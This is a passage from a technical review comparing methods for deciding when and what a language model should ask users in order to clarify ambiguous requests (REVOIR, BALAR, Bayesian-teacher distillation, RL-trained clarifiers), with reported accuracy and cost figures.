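1. A language model proposes up to five things the user might mean. It then scores from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores, divided by their total, become the weights.
2. The model writes a response based on these weights and grades it against each candidate intent. The weighted average of the grades is the value of acting now.
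3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it plays a user with each candidate intent in turn, answers as that user would, updates the weights, and writes and grades a new response. The weighted average grade, minus the cost to the user of reading and answering, is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise responds.

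If the user can correct a response, the value of acting also includes the value a correction would add. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight.

Many other methods ask the question that most reduces uncertainty, but that isn't always the most useful question. Suppose half the users who write "clean up this paragraph" make mostly spelling mistakes and half make mostly grammatical ones, regardless of which edit they want. Asking which kind they make would provide 0.69 nats of information, but the answer wouldn't change the response. Asking "Shall I change the style?" would provide only 0.53 nats, but would raise the probability of giving the user the right edit from 0.73 to 0.95.

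Under REVOIR's scoring instructions, the model judges whether the user's words fit an intent. The instructions do not mention how common the intent is, so the weights are not quite a posterior. A model that followed them literally might give error-fixing, a new style and a shorter text a third each, instead of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. It would then estimate a 67% chance of guessing wrong and ask the user even if a question had a loss of 0.3. For the original users, asking is slightly worse than guessing, which has a loss of 0.27. For the users of the presentation software, only 20% of whom want errors fixed, asking cuts the loss from 0.80 to 0.30. Ignoring base rates leads to too many questions, but it gives some protection when the base rates are wrong.

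### Ambiguous questions and household tasks

The first test used 380 cases based on 200 ambiguous questions. In each case, a simulated user had one reading of the question in mind, and a language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when its first answer ended the conversation. In ordinary prompting, the model writes a line of reasoning and then either asks the user a question or answers. REVOIR's word budget is the number of words the user is willing to read and write without penalty.

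| Method | Questions asked | Answer score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21,500 |
| Ordinary prompting, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 73,900 |

The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking and 0.619 when given the right answer to rephrase, so there was little room for improvement. With the smallest budget, REVOIR did about as well as ordinary prompting with half the questions, but it used four times as many tokens.

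When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6. Including corrections, users had to clarify a total of 3.9 times. With ordinary prompting, the total rose from 3.8 to 5.1.

REVOIR had a clearer advantage with GPT-5.4-mini, scoring higher than ordinary prompting at all five levels of reasoning effort. More effort improved ordinary prompting only slightly and inconsistently, and above the "low" setting the model asked very few questions. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to compose the answer and do little to consider whether the user meant something else. This is a drawback for rare intents, which a model can often identify only by asking.

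Unusually, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher by answering immediately than with any of the methods that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from several versions of the film. IntentRL trains models to cover several readings in this way. The grading here did not penalize the extra length.

The second test took place in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepared breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR ran on Llama 3.1 70B, with some users' preferences in its prompt as examples. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences when the test user was among the examples and 56.0% when the user was new. The second figure is fairer because the prompt did not include that user's preferences. REVOIR asked roughly two questions per task. A policy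 fine-tuned to ask questions asked nearly ten and satisfied 44.1% of preferences for users in the examples and 42.9% for new users. A model told every preference in advance satisfied only 65.5%.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) uses the language model only for qualitative judgements and applies Bayes' rule in a conventional program. Before the conversation starts, the model divides the ambiguity into dimensions. For a patient with headaches, one dimension might be whether the cause is vascular, and another whether the attacks are acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each possible value of a dimension likely, neutral or unlikely, and labels the possible answers to each prepared question in the same way. The program converts the labels into priors and likelihoods, asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates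 its belief after each reply. If the prepared questions can't resolve the ambiguity in the remaining turns, the model adds a new dimension.

Labelling each intent "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely" gives a coarse prior. In a worked example, these labels become probabilities of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. If the model labelled fixing errors likely, a new style neutral and a shorter text unlikely, these probabilities would replace 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05 for the three intents. An intent held by one user in a thousand would get the same "unlikely" label as one held by one in twenty.

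On 140 multiple-choice medical cases, BALAR with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right 73.6% of the time, a relative gain of 30.5% over the best competing method. When given all the patient's information, the same model was right 83.6% of the time. But Echarghaoui and colleagues had chosen BALAR's settings using the same cases they reported results on. When they chose the settings using separate cases, BALAR beat the best competitor in four of six comparisons across three benchmarks and two models.

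### Training a model on explicit inference

Explicit inference can be slowest for the unusual requests where it would help most. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate sentences into short probabilistic programs, which a separate engine then uses for inference. Some of its examples use rejection sampling, which generates possible situations at random and keeps those that fit what the speaker said. In the slide example, only 439 users in a million send the instruction that mentions the slide, so this method would have to simulate about 2,300 users to find one who does.

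Wong and colleagues proposed training a language model on the engine's results. The model could then answer directly or suggest answers for the engine to check and correct, much as Stuhlmüller and colleagues had used their learned mapping. Wong and colleagues left open how a system should choose between these two uses when a request arrives.

Two groups have since trained models to ask questions without running the explicit calculation. Echarghaoui and colleagues used records of BALAR's medical conversations to train a student model, Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model, which was held fixed, then read each of the student's conversations and chose the diagnosis. Accuracy was 67.5% before training, 72.9% after the student learned to imitate BALAR, and 75.6% after further reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded questions that made the larger model more certain of a diagnosis, whether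 or not that diagnosis was correct. The student had to ask 25 questions per patient, and even after training, typically only about five to seven were distinct.

The more striking results come from a teacher that is not a language model. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a small Bayesian program that tracks a probability distribution over a hidden state and asks the most informative question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce its questions and its written beliefs on three puzzles:

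- In circuit decoding, the model tests hidden logic circuits and works out their remaining outputs.
- In film recommendation, it compares pairs of films with a simulated user ten times, then recommends a film the user has not seen.
- In word guessing, it finds a secret word among 40 from letter-by-letter feedback.

| | Before training | Student | Bayesian teacher | Best language model reported by the benchmark |
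|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit accuracy | 0.7% | 97.4% | 100% | 39.8% |
| Film score (out of 100) | 50.4 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 84.3 |
| Guesses needed to find the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | not comparable |

The best reported model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, so current models can do better than the last column shows. The improvement from training is still very large.

Students had to write out their beliefs to do well on two of the puzzles. Those trained only on the teacher's questions and decisions picked the user's favourite unseen film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for students that also wrote out their beliefs. On circuits, where the questions reveal most of the answer, writing out beliefs made almost no difference. The successful students are therefore only partly amortized, since they still write out an explicit belief at every turn, although they need no separate program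 to calculate it. In about 2% of word games, a student crossed the secret word off its list by mistake and then repeated one wrong guess until its turns ran out.

When Li and colleagues replaced the Bayesian teacher for circuits with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model much larger than the students, the students learned to ask questions in the right format but solved almost none of the puzzles. Students trained on two of the puzzles also did no better than the untrained model on the third, whereas the gains from fine-tuning on a Bayesian assistant's guesses had transferred from flights to hotels and shopping. The Bayesian teacher also needs a complete list of hypotheses and a likelihood for each. These are easy to supply for 40 words but not for everything a user might want.

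### Learning to ask without an explicit belief

A model can also learn which questions to ask from how its conversations turn out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started from very detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed between 1 and 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a request for an image. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions. They trained the assistant with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of the removed details that its final description included. The training did not require it to list intents or calculate probabilities.

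When Qwen3-8B could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had learned to ask better questions but not to guess better.

The skill carried over to conversations with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants completed 456 rounds in which they tried to recreate an image through the assistant and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, and the final images' similarity to the target improved about twice as much. Rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534, though participants read and wrote more words in total because each question and answer was longer.

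The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. In tests with simulated users, when the model could choose when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with impatient simulated users brought no clear benefit. REVOIR's rule addresses this decision, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same task. Pranav M R and colleagues compared their model only with its untrained version.

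### When one model fills every role

In REVOIR, one language model lists the intents, scores them, plays the user and grades the responses. BALAR also relies on a single model for all its judgements. The main objection to both is that the model's mistakes about users carry over into the calculation. For example, if the model lists only kinds of error-fixing as possible intents behind "clean up this paragraph", every simulated user will want errors fixed. Asking a clarifying question then appears to have no value, so REVOIR corrects the errors without asking.

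Asking the user a question can repair a smaller omission. If the list includes fixing errors and changing the style but not shortening the text, the correct weights for the two listed intents are 0.77 and 0.23. A 23% chance of guessing wrong justifies asking a question, which has a loss of 0.1, and the user can reply that the text is too long. REVOIR revises its list after every message, so it can then add shortening. The user's reply is evidence from outside the model, and much of the benefit of explicit inference may come from obtaining such evidence more often.

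The kitchen experiment gives some idea of how much the objection matters. The table shows the share of preferences that REVOIR satisfied for new users when it tracked complete sets of preferences, each with its own weight, and when it tracked a separate probability for each preference.

| What REVOIR tracked | Without example users | With example users |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sets of preferences | 33.0% | 50.2% |
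| Each preference separately | 49.5% | 56.0% |

Ordinary prompting satisfied 36.8%, so the explicit calculation in the top left cell brought no benefit. Adding example users raised that figure by 17 points without changing the calculation, which supports the objection that the model had lacked a good prior. But tracking each preference separately helped almost as much without adding any data about users. The model evidently contained more information about people's preferences than its scores for complete sets reflected. The figures in the top row varied by about 8 points between test splits, so small differences mean little.

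Similarly, when Echarghaoui and colleagues stopped BALAR from adding dimensions during the conversation, accuracy on the medical cases fell from 67.9% to 58.6%. The same model had proposed both the original dimensions and the later ones, so it could fill in some of what it had left out once it had seen more of the conversation. Su and Cardie's models likewise recognized most ambiguous questions when asked about them, but answered them anyway. Explicit inference can help a model use such knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge of users that the model lacks.

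Simulated users make it hard to tell how often that knowledge is lacking. In BALAR's tests with the larger model, Qwen2.5 32B played both the assistant and the user, so an intent that this model would never think of was unlikely to come up. REVOIR's simulated users ran on a different model, GPT-4o-mini. REVOIR still performed well when these users answered a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess," but this tests how it handles missing answers, not unexpected wishes.

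*Rational Clarification* also reports a check in which people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. The simulated user was therefore somewhat too strict, which could make clarification look more valuable than it is.

### Costs, and the failures each method could repair

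REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as ordinary prompting in the test with the small Llama model. BALAR made an average of 84 to 362 language model calls per conversation, although many could run at the same time. The trained models do not need this extra computation. Training reduced the token use of Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant from 5,563 to 2,698 per round because it reasoned less before each question.

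A developer could save money by running the explicit calculation only when the learned model is uncertain, but this would miss the rare intents to which the model confidently assigns a low probability.

REVOIR should help with rare intents because it can ask when the user's words leave the intent unclear, and because it scores each intent separately, so a common intent is less likely to crowd out a rare one. For example, if the user says the text has to fit on one slide, the model has to judge how well each candidate intent fits those words. It may still judge badly, since it is the same network.

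When the teacher calculates a posterior for the student to train on, the target for an instruction is the same however often that instruction appears in the training data. A developer can therefore include as many rare cases as the student needs without making rare intents look more common.

Population shift is the strongest reason for keeping the calculation explicit. A developer who knows that 70% of users want a shorter text can put this into BALAR's prior, or give REVOIR profiles of typical users, without retraining anything. The kitchen results suggest that such profiles help with new users from the same population. A student trained on explicit inference has its teacher's prior built into its parameters, so it would go wrong under population shift in the same way as any other learned mapping. The assistant trained on photographs has a similar limitation, because it has learned which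 details people tend to leave out of requests for images.

None of these methods, as built, suits a user who changes their mind. Suppose someone writes "Fix the typos and change nothing else" and then "it's too long". REVOIR's scoring instructions penalize an intent if any of the user's replies contradicts it, so both fixing typos and shortening would score badly. BALAR and the teacher in Li and colleagues' work also assume that the hidden state stays fixed, and Pranav M R and colleagues' participants had the target image in front of them throughout.

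If a program does the arithmetic, it would be simple to add a probability that the user's intent has changed since the last message. A student model could also learn to allow for such changes, but only from conversations in which users change their minds.
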